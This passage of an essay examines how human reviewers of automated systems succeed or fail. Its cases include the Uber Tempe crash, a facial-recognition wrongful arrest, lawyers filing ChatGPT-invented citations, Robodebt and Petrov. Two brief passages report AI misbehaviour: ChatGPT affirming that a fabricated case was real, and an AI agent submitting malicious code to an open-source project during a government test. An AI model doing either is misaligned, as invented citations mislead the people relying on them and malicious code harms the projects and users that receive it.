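But Uber had also removed several safeguards. About five months earlier, it had stopped sending a second operator in each car. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, that system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors. When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car and installed a camera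 system that chimes if the driver looks away for several seconds.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop, which he had not committed. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that facial-recognition software had wrongly flagged his driving-licence photo as a likely match for a man on the shop's security video. Police then showed his photo and five others to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person, and she picked him out.

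The detective was under little time pressure, since more than a year passed between the theft and the arrest. He was also free to treat the match as a weak lead and find out where Williams had been on the day of the theft.

The line-up included the face the software had picked, so it could not independently confirm the match. Software that searches a huge collection of photos for the most similar face will usually find someone who resembles the thief, even if the thief's own photo isn't there. A witness who then sees that face among five less similar ones is likely to choose it, repeating the software's mistake.

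A magistrate also reviewed the case before approving the arrest warrant. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a page by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, the lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the application. If so, she could have refused the warrant but lacked the facts that would have given her a reason to.

In the London police trials, an identity check in the street could expose a false match within minutes, but Williams spent about 30 hours in custody after he was falsely matched. Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay him $300,000, and under the settlement its police may no longer hold line-ups based solely on a facial-recognition lead. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit to such line-ups.

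That rule changes the procedure, which seems more promising than warning officers to be careful. Metro Times, a Detroit newspaper, reported that wrongful arrests had continued after the police barred officers from arresting anyone based on a match alone. According to the ACLU of Maryland, police in most known US cases had been warned about relying on the match and made the arrest anyway.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

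In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and in March 2023 his firm filed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the brief because the first lawyer was not admitted to practise in that court. This made the colleague the human in the loop, but he did not look up the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

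Either lawyer could have looked up the decisions in a legal database in a few minutes, and neither had to file the brief as it stood. The first lawyer did ask ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes, but such a check is worth very little because it relies on the source of the error.

The problem continued despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with material invented by AI. It contained more than 500 cases by the end of 2025. Many involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation, whereas lawyers should.

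### Robodebt, where nobody checked

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed the human reviewer. The government already compared benefit claimants' declared income with their tax records, and staff used to investigate mismatches, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, claimants received a letter and had to explain the difference themselves. If they didn't, the system often spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that.

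Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had failed to declare A$1,000 for each fortnight she claimed. Someone with her payslips would see the mistake at once.

The government eventually refunded or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion in debts for over 400,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and severely criticised ministers and senior officials.

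Putting staff back into the process would not have been enough by itself, because a reviewer who had to apply the same averaging rule would have calculated the same wrong debts more slowly. Some staff saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors about it but had no power to stop the letters.

### Two successful refusals

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

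Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He therefore had evidence independent of the satellites, and he knew enough about the system to doubt it. But he also said he had not been certain. One correct dismissal can't show how well he could tell real alarms from false ones, since an officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision.

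The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a more recent case. During a test in July 2026, an AI agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, and the maintainer, who approves changes to the project's code, rejected it.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out Robodebt, which had no reviewer for most debts, and the maintainer.

| Reviewer | What they saw | Time | Could they refuse? | Who took the blame |
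|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors | Flagged claims without the patients' files | 1.2 seconds per claim on average | On paper | Mainly Cigna |
| Uber's operator | A clear view of the road, if she looked | Two to four seconds | Yes | The operator in court, and Uber as well in the NTSB's report |
| Detroit detective | The match and the line-up result | Months | Yes | The detective and the city |
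| Lawyer who signed | The brief and its citations | Enough to look them up | Yes | The lawyers and their firm |
| Petrov | The alarm, and nothing on ground radar | Minutes | Yes | Petrov, whom his superiors reprimanded for not keeping his log |

Petrov had a source of information that could contradict the machine, and he used it. Cigna's doctors had no such source in front of them, while the operator, the detective and the lawyers had one within reach but didn't use it. Time alone doesn't explain why some reviews succeeded and others failed, since Petrov had minutes and the detective had months.

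### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that news coverage of accidents helps put operators in that position. An earlier abstract, *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* (University of Miami School of Law), connects the idea with the assurance that a human in the loop can always overrule the machine. After an accident, people who believe that assurance will naturally ask why the operator didn't intervene.

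One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were more used to monitoring than flying. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made things worse. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

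Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator seems to have had a chance to act. Elish bases this on the case of the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Its manufacturer got the blame. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the accidents became public.

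The Tempe crash meets both conditions. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator, Vasquez. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

Some of that blame was fair. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and she had a clear view and probably enough time to react. But the NTSB points to decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had relied on her to do this alone, at night, with the car's emergency braking switched off. Elish's definition emphasizes limited control, which tends to obscure the fact that a person can deserve some blame and still be given blame that belongs to others.

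To assign blame, it helps to ask whether a careful person in the reviewer's place would have caught the error, and whether the organisation should have expected an ordinary person to miss it. In Tempe the answer to both is yes, so Vasquez and Uber were both at fault. A careful doctor could not have caught Cigna's errors at 1.2 seconds a claim. The patients sued the company, and if their allegations are true, most of the responsibility lies there, so a reviewer with very little control doesn't always take the blame.

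The lawyers in *Mata* clearly deserved blame because they chose the tool, had time to check its output and vouched for the result. The detective also had time and authority, though the lawsuit alleged that Detroit had not trained its officers in the dangers of the technology. Robodebt had no reviewer at the end of the process to blame, which may have made it harder for ministers and senior officials to deflect responsibility.

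### What case reports leave out

A well-documented case can show that human review failed and how, such as when a line-up repeats the software's mistake or an alert comes too late to be useful. To know how often review fails, we would also need to count the errors that reviewers caught.

Errors that human reviewers catch rarely leave a public record. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Some operators may have prevented a death by braking in time. A lawyer who finds an invented case in a draft and deletes it won't appear in Charlotin's database, nor will one whose invented case nobody notices. Even Petrov's decision did not become widely known until the 1990s.

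The failures that become public are not typical either. Van Terheyden was a doctor who understood his test results and was willing to spend seven months on a $350 bill, and Williams had the ACLU's help. The ACLU of Maryland lists six lawsuits over wrongful arrests after false matches, but that list would not include someone who spent a night in jail and couldn't find a lawyer.

Knowing how a case ended also makes the reviewer's mistake look more unusual than it may have been. About 23 minutes before the crash, Vasquez drove the same stretch of road and looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Nothing happened, and the NTSB found out only because it was investigating the crash on the next lap.
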